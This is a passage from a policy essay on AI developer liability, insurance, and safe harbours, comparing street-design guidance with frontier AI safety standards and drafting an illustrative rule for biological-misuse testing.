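Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The developer must choose one of three safety programmes. The first three columns below give Ramakrishnan's figures. The fourth multiplies the risk by $5 billion, the most the developer can lose.

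| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected liability | Total cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the basic programme is cheapest for the company, although the comprehensive one would prevent another $1.8 billion in expected damage. Under negligence, the company would escape liability if a court accepted its precautions as reasonable. If the advanced programme met that standard, the company would choose it, because it would cost $50 million, compared with a total of $60 million for the basic one. A clear voluntary standard could help by indicating which precautions a court is likely to accept.

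But if courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the company would still save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. The example therefore gives only limited support to negligence, and Ramakrishnan accepts that neither rule gives developers enough reason to prevent harm they could never pay for. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, which favours strict liability, proposes punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

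#### Can a few companies have a custom?

Custom is useful evidence when it reflects what a trade has learned over many years. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts should give AI practices that much weight yet, because the practices are new and a handful of companies may set them. AI engineers, unlike doctors, also have no licensing body, so courts have less reason to defer to what the profession normally does.

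A plaintiff may not need to prove that a precaution was customary, since the court in *The T. J. Hooper* expected tugs to carry radios whether or not this was customary. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that a developer with safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them. In a small industry, one competitor's safeguard may be enough to show that others could have used it.

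Finding an expert to explain this to a jury may be harder. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded and staff many independent testing organisations, which also depend on those companies for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that if a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury should be able to find negligence without further evidence of carelessness.

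### What have courts decided so far?

| Case | Court | Safety argument | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal court, Florida | The chatbot lacked safeguards for a teenage user | Key claims allowed to proceed in May 2025; settlement reported in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | State court, San Francisco | OpenAI cites its own safety testing in its defence | Pending |
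| Elizabeth Mall's suit against OpenAI | Federal court, Florida | The complaint cites OpenAI's published safety standards | Filed in July 2026 |
| Eight states' suits against OpenAI | State courts | OpenAI made unfounded safety claims | Filed in October 2026 |
| *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* | State court, San Francisco | Five developers cannot control catastrophic risks | Filed in November 2026 |

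The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia*, in which a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot after her son's suicide. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the mother's claims concerned specific design features. The judge did not decide whether the company had breached a safety standard. The case settled, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

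OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its court filings. If judges accept that description, plaintiffs may have to prove negligence instead of relying on product liability. In product liability cases, some American courts do not let a company tell the jury that it followed industry standards, because liability depends on whether the product was defective, regardless of how careful its maker was.

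In *Raine*, OpenAI argued that it had tested the model thoroughly before release and that its published safety scorecard showed the model had passed. The Superior Court of California's coordination order (2026) lists *Raine* among the twelve cases that the court grouped together that February. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described the families as still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

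In April 2026 a federal judge in California let another wrongful death case, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, continue alongside the state cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge doubted the state cases would resolve every issue. The ruling was procedural, so it did not address the standard of care.

Two suits concern a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In the *Elizabeth Mall Complaint* (2026), an injured woman notes that OpenAI's non-profit parent is responsible for publishing the company's safety standards. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. If a court accepts that argument, it may never consider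 whether OpenAI followed its own standards.

The eight states rely more directly on broken promises. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their complaints cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research. A state that sues over misleading claims may not have to prove that a broken promise caused a particular injury, so such suits could be an easier way to enforce a company's commitments.

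Only the November case is mainly about catastrophe. In it, four non-profits want a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings at length, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. No ruling is known, and the non-profits may struggle to persuade a court to act before a catastrophe happens.

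### How does the EU's new product liability law treat AI?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were not careless. The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

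Only individuals can seek compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. A company such as Hugging Face could not use the directive to recover the cost of a hack.

The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, the court presumes that a product was defective if:

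- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court requires it
- the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

A developer's own framework and the EU's voluntary code of practice are not mandatory requirements, so breaching them would not trigger the presumption. Breaching the AI Act itself might trigger it, if a court regarded the relevant duty as a product safety requirement. A judge could still use voluntary documents to help decide how much safety people were entitled to expect.

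A manufacturer can generally defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It is still liable for defects caused by its software updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. The EU dropped a separate AI Liability Directive, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* notes, so negligence claims still depend on each country's law.

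### Do lawsuits encourage vague promises?

A developer that documents a danger creates evidence that it knew about it, which can increase the damages it has to pay. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect plaintiffs to demand internal safety evaluations and records of attempts to make models misbehave. A cautious company might therefore test less, or make its promises vaguer, as American road agencies do with "liability neutral" wording. Nobody appears to have measured whether lawsuits have had this effect on AI developers.

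Vagueness can also weaken a company's defense. In *Raine*, OpenAI could point to its safety testing because it had done the tests and published the results. A company with no records would find it harder to show that it had been careful. Courts also limit how plaintiffs can use a company's later improvements as evidence, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making them.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could discourage silence by increasing damages when a developer failed to investigate and disclose a harmful incident, or failed to hire independent evaluators. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability rule would fully solve the problem, and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate their risks before anyone is hurt.

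A safe harbour instead rewards developers that follow an approved standard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting participating developers from negligence and similar claims when users misuse their models. A weaker version would presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five organisations to certify AI companies. Certification would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

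AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, which gives the certifiers a reason to be lenient. A contributor to the newsletter Hyperdimensional writes that companies can already cite compliance with industry standards as evidence of care, so full protection would shift the law in their favour. A safe harbour can also protect bad practice. If AASHTO's 1981 advice against protected bike lanes had carried such protection, cities would have had even less reason to question it.

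### Do insurers demand safety standards?

Insurers can make voluntary precautions hard to avoid by refusing to cover companies that don't take them. According to Tech Policy Press, concern among cyber insurers in the 2010s made multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) a normal precaution.

With AI, many insurers have withdrawn instead. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a press report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Insurers that exclude a risk have no reason to tell customers how to reduce it.

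Some start-ups are trying to build a market for AI insurance. An employee of one, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, writes for the Institute for Law & AI that the company and competitors such as Armilla AI and Testudo help insurers price AI risks. These start-ups may eventually require customers to follow particular standards, but no insurer is publicly known to require a frontier developer to follow a safety framework.

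Insurance also depends on liability. A company that doesn't expect to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to buy cover, so the Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) argue that insurance is unlikely to work on its own. Until courts decide when developers have to pay, insurers will have few judgments to help them set premiums.

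## Where does the comparison between streets and AI hold, and where does it fail?

Street design guides are a useful precedent for AI standards where experts are still learning what works and can correct their mistakes, but a poor one for preventing catastrophes. Engineers can redesign a junction after a few crashes, but if an AI model helps someone start an epidemic, its developer may be unable to correct the mistake.

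Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use street design guides as a model for AI standards. Scholars have looked instead to building codes, medicine, aviation and nuclear power.

### Which fields have scholars compared with AI?

*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) includes a "building code" for AI. An authority would check each system against mandatory rules, and nobody could sell it without the authority's approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that governments consider an approval scheme for frontier AI like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a company may sell a new drug.

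Sharma (*Setting a Higher Bar*, 2023) takes a different lesson from medicine and proposes licensing the engineers who build AI. An independent professional body would write the engineers' codes of conduct and practice guidelines, and courts would use these to judge malpractice claims. This is closer to how street guides work, because experts would write the guidance and the law would give it force.

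*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that some of aviation's requirements for certifying software would suit the documents that govern AI, but not AI systems themselves. A safety framework is a fixed text, so a reviewer can check whether it states where it applies and what evidence would show compliance. A model's behaviour is much harder to specify, and aviation's certifiers acknowledge that their existing methods don't work for AI.

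*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who study domestic AI safety rules often borrow from nuclear power, aviation, medicine and finance, and are fairly optimistic about adapting what works there. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares AI with finance, medicine and aviation and concludes, more cautiously, that none of them provides a complete template.

Most of these comparisons are to mature approval systems. Street guides show an earlier stage, when experts publish advice, users depart from some of it, and governments make parts of it binding. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) expected AI safety to develop similarly, with early practices growing into national and international standards.

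### How alike are the two fields?

| Feature | Streets | Frontier AI | Effect on the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes and follows the guidance | Public road authorities | Competing companies | Helps on conflicts of interest, hurts on competition |
| Licensed engineers | Common | None required | Hurts |
| Measurable outcomes | Crashes and injuries | Test results and some incidents | Hurts for catastrophes, helps for common harms |
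| Speed of change | Twelve years between AASHTO's bicycle guides | New models and guidance within months | Helps voluntary guidance, hurts fixed rules |
| Local variation | Each city can build differently | One model serves many countries | Mostly hurts |
| Type of harm | Local and repeated | May be widespread and unprecedented | Hurts most |

In both fields, the organisations that follow the guidance help to write it, so they have a reason to prefer undemanding advice. But road authorities do not compete for customers. Ohio will still run the same roads if it spends an extra year making a junction safer, while an AI developer that spends an extra year on safety may lose much of its business.

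Road authorities also rely on qualified engineers. The MUTCD, the federal manual on signs and signals, leaves many decisions to an engineering study or to "engineering judgment", according to the National Academies digest on liability. AI engineers need no licence. Under Sharma's proposal, an engineer could refuse an order to skip a safety check because they could lose their licence for obeying it.

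Critics argue that AI engineering is too new to have professional standards. Sharma replies that other professions started with crude minimum standards and refined them later. A licence does not guarantee good advice, since qualified engineers followed AASHTO's mistaken 1981 advice for decades. But flexible guidance is riskier when no individual is accountable for the judgements it leaves open.

Police and hospitals record crashes, so researchers can compare streets even if they disagree about the results. When NACTO criticised the MUTCD, it could cite pedestrian deaths at a 40-year high. Nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened, so AI developers measure what a model can do and infer the risk. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) contrasts AI with air pollution, for which a regulator can set a numerical limit. The difference is smaller for common AI harms such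 as intrusions into computer systems, which researchers could count much as they count crashes.

AI guidance also appears much faster than street guidance. The Frontier Model Forum published five technical reports between April 2025 and February 2026, on subjects such as capability tests, risk thresholds and outside assessments. Lawmakers struggle to keep up. Mueller and Yoo write that European officials spent over a year drafting an AI Act for single-purpose systems, then had to rework it when ChatGPT became popular. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* warned that traditional engineering standards for self-driving cars could take decades.

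A developer can also replace a faulty model sooner than a city can rebuild a street, which can limit the damage from a mistake. Replacing the model does not help if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it work), because the developer cannot recall the copies.

Local variation helped improve street design. New York published its own street manual in 2009, Los Angeles in 2011, Boston in 2012 and Chicago in 2013, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Writing the Manual* (2013). Each city could try a design without endangering people elsewhere. A frontier model serves many countries at once, so a weak safeguard in one place can cause harm in another.

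Variation makes more sense for AI products than for streets, because a chatbot open to everyone needs different safeguards from a version for vetted laboratories. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on their safeguards separately for each major way they deploy a model.

The most serious difference is the type of harm. A bad junction injures a few people at a time, and an engineer can visit and rebuild it. Even AASHTO's 1981 mistake caused harm one street at a time. A single AI model could contribute to thousands of deaths in one event, and its developer would have no earlier cases to learn from.

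### What is the case for following the street guides?

Mueller and Yoo defend voluntary AI standards as imperfect but the best option available. They argue that standards work better when they follow experience. In the 1980s, the international standards body ISO planned an elaborate set of rules for connecting computers, which many governments backed but which proved too complicated. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a rival body, judged proposals by whether they worked in practice, and its methods became the basis of the internet. NACTO's first bikeway guide similarly drew on lanes that cities had already built.

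Internet engineers could wait for evidence because a failed design mostly wasted time and money. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that waiting for proven AI safeguards could expose the public to avoidable danger, but argue that an untested standard may give only an illusion of safety. That risk is a good reason to be careful about writing a particular test into law, but a weaker reason to let developers release models without any testing.

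Rival guides can also correct each other's errors, as NACTO's did when AASHTO would not endorse protected bike lanes. Mueller and Yoo give a similar example from the web. Its inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, and several browser developers grew tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force, so they founded a separate body, the World Wide Web Consortium.

Competition between guides worked for bike lanes partly because cities answer to residents, some of whom wanted safer streets. An AI developer has more reason to choose the standard that is cheapest to meet. Mueller and Yoo accept that critics may fear a race to the bottom, but they expect the threat of regulation to discourage one.

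Fire codes suggest a firmer safeguard, which is to have the government choose the standard. The United States has two main fire codes, one from the International Code Council and one from the National Fire Protection Association, according to Headwaters Economics' *Fire Code*. When a local government adopts one, a builder cannot pick the other because it is cheaper. AI standards bodies could compete in the same way if a regulator, not the developer, chose between their standards.

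The third advantage is exceptions, which keep a binding rule workable in unforeseen cases. Just as a road designer can obtain a design exception, an AI developer could get approval to use a better test than the one in the rule.

However, flexible rules depend on the people who apply them. The planner Don Kostelec told Streetsblog USA in *Memo to Buttigieg* (2021) that about three-quarters of the MUTCD is guidance, which lets some engineers build good things for pedestrians and cyclists but gives others "an easy out". An exception could also do more damage in AI, because a road exception affects one site, while an exception for a popular model could affect hundreds of millions of people. A public body should therefore approve each exception. It should let developers change how they show that a model is safe, but not excuse them from showing it.

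### What is the case against?

Safety rules often improve after people die. The Cocoanut Grove nightclub fire in Boston killed 492 people in 1942, and a commentary in *Governing* cites it as an example of what fire codes exist to prevent. Aviation became more than 1,000 times safer as regulation tightened, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), although better aircraft must also have helped. Regulators in these fields could learn from many separate accidents, but if an AI model helped someone release a dangerous virus, the first disaster could be worse than all of those fires and crashes combined.

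Supporters of gradual standards can reply that developers can learn without a catastrophe by studying tests, failed attacks and near misses. *Beyond Training* describes a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis to improve the EU's system for reporting AI incidents by copying two aviation practices. Companies' incident reports would not be tied to liability, and independent authorities would investigate the incidents.

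This reply is convincing for hacking, where incidents such as the intrusion at Hugging Face are serious but limited. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because failed attempts may be rare or secret and may reveal little about how a successful attack would happen. Developers need precautions before the first successful attack, even though the evidence for any particular precaution will be poor.

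Another objection is that guidance can entrench its authors' interests. One of the men behind the first US fire code ran a sprinkler company, and Places Journal argues that the code served both public safety and the industry from the start. The two interests partly coincided because sprinklers put out fires. AI developers' interests may fit the public's less well, since a developer gains from standards that are cheap for it to meet or expensive for a smaller rival.

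The committee writing the EU's AI standards shows how large industry's role can be. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, accuses technology companies of writing the rules for their own products. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) notes that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Only 9 per cent came from civil society. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the AI Act relies unusually heavily on industry-shaped standards and codes compared with earlier EU product rules.

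Companies also try to shape the law directly. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

The European Commission (2025) told the campaigners that it was much more involved in the AI standards than usual, with several officials following the work. Mueller and Yoo add that large companies also dominate public consultations and lobby legislators, so having a government do the drafting does not remove their influence. They also note that hardware makers, cloud providers and model developers often want different things.

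Voting rules may matter more than attendance. Standards bodies usually decide by consensus, which does not require unanimity. Mueller and Yoo imagine a committee in which civil society holds 15 per cent of the seats and most of its representatives object to a proposal. The committee could still declare a consensus if nearly everyone else agreed and had seriously considered the objections. A rule that required agreement within each group would prevent this, but it would also let any group, including the companies, block a standard that everyone else wanted.

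### Should regulators start with principles or specific rules?

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, ask how specific the legal requirements for frontier developers should be. A rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, requires or forbids a particular act. A principle states an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and leaves people to decide how to meet it.

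Rules tell companies in advance what is legal, and regulators can enforce them cheaply. But they go out of date, and companies may follow their wording without serving their purpose, or exploit loopholes, as Schuett and colleagues illustrate with Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal. Principles last longer and cover more unforeseen cases, but they cost more to enforce and leave companies less sure of what the law requires. A principle of this kind is binding, unlike a recommendation in a street guide.

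Schuett and colleagues applied their framework to nine AI safety practices and found that the right level of detail varied. Regulators could already specify what information developers must report. Testing methods, by contrast, were "more art than science". Testers have to draw out a model's full abilities with carefully written prompts, software tools and extra training. The developer's staff usually know best how to do this, and the best method can differ between models.

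They therefore recommended starting with broad principles, overseeing developers closely and quickly building expertise in government. Regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. The requirements would become more specific as methods improved. US nuclear regulation moved the other way, from detailed rules towards principles, so fields do not all have to follow the same path.

The recommendation assumes that regulators can judge a company's precautions more easily than they can write detailed rules, and that large developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, but they admit that this could support either principles or rules, because a company with the wrong incentives might interpret a principle too generously or exploit a loophole in a rule.

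Governments have gained some of the necessary experience since 2024. By May 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had completed more than 40 model assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). But broad principles without close oversight would leave developers to judge themselves, much as California's SB 53 does.

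A regulator could also require a safety case, in which the developer uses evidence to argue that its model is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that this gives the work to the people who know most about the model and avoids writing poor practices into law. But reviewers have to make subjective judgements, may favour a company, and may come to depend on industry for their knowledge.

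### Illustration: testing for help with biological weapons

Suppose a government wants developers to test whether a model can help with biological weapons before they release it. The three versions of the rule below, and "Standard B", are invented to show how the wording would have to change as the rule gained legal force.

#### As advice

> Before releasing a new model, developers should test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. They should test it with and without its safeguards, and compare the help it gives with what people can already get elsewhere.

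A guide can explain why testing matters and describe several methods without defining "help", but this leaves a lot for the tester to decide. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the developer Reflection ran before releasing its model Beam. The trial tested whether Beam gave novices more help than an existing model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Assessors looked for 14 elements that a workable plan would need, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

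Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but warned that the sample was small and included a significant outlier. It treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several. The trial would satisfy most of the advice above, although it could easily have missed a real difference between the models.

If each developer compares its model only with the latest rival, every release may seem to add little risk, even if the total help available grows each year. Comparing each model with a fixed set of older tools would reveal that growth.

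#### As a cited standard

> A developer may not release a covered model until the model has passed the test in Standard B, 2026 edition. The regulator may approve a different test for one model if the developer shows in writing that that test would detect the same danger at least as well. The regulator must publish its reasons, and the approval expires after six months.

An AI safety standard must define "covered model", including how large an update has to be before the developer must test again. It must also specify whether "release" includes access for a few trusted testers or use by the developer's own staff.

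"Help" needs a definition that every developer can apply, but developers do not yet share one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows that Anthropic refers to significant help for people with undergraduate degrees in science or technical subjects, while Google DeepMind refers to help for "low to medium resourced actors". Unlike earlier versions, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy did not specify in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises another framework for naming biology tests without giving the scores that would trigger safeguards.

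Standard B would therefore need a pass mark and a minimum number of participants. Suppose it scores plans out of 100, and a model passes only if the trial rules out an improvement of 10 points or more. Suppose also that individual scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points, and that the groups with and without the model get the same average score.

| Participants in each group | 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's effect | Does the model pass? |
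|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29 points worse to 29 points better | No |
| 50 | 8 points worse to 8 points better | Yes |

With five people in each group, the trial finds no difference but cannot rule out a large one. If the standard set no sample size or required level of certainty, a developer could run a tiny trial and report finding no significant help.

Some parts of such a standard already exist. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, follows AEF-1, a standard for evaluators. SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, requests versions without safety filters, and discloses which versions it received. A government could make these procedures binding sooner than a pass mark, because checking whether an evaluator had access is easier than agreeing on how much help from a model is dangerous.

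With a fixed edition, everyone knows which test applies, but someone has to replace the edition when it becomes outdated. North Carolina has frozen changes to its building codes until 2031, according to Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *NFPA President warns states against weakening safety codes* (2026). A similar freeze on Standard B could leave developers running a 2026 test on 2031 models. The exception process would allow better tests, but only for developers that asked to use them. The law should also require the regulator to review the edition by a set date.

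#### As a safe harbour

> If someone claims that a developer failed to test whether a model could help with biological weapons, the court will presume that the testing was reasonable if an approved independent assessor certified before release that the developer had followed Standard B, 2026 edition. The developer loses this protection if it withheld relevant evidence from the assessor or knew of a danger the testing missed.

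Under this version, a developer may release a model without using Standard B, but must then defend its testing in court without the presumption. Drafters must state exactly which claims the presumption covers. Here it covers only claims of careless testing, so a victim could still argue that the developer let someone steal the model or ignored warnings after release.

| Question | Advice | Cited standard | Safe harbour |
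|---|---|---|---|
| Which model does it cover? | Any new model | Models and updates that meet a legal definition | The exact version that the assessor certified |
| What counts as dangerous help? | The developer decides | A score in the 2026 edition | The same score |
| Who checks the test? | Nobody has to | The regulator | An approved independent assessor |
| Can the developer use another test? | Yes | With the regulator's approval | Yes, but without the protection |
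| What if it does no test? | No penalty | It may not release the model | It has a weaker defence if someone sues |

The safe harbour needs the most precise wording about time. A developer might obtain a certificate in January, learn in March that the test misses a serious danger, and release the model in April. Without the clause on known dangers, it could keep its protection just because it had followed the 2026 edition. Applying that clause would require a court to decide what the developer knew in April, so the developer would need to keep records of what its staff found and when.
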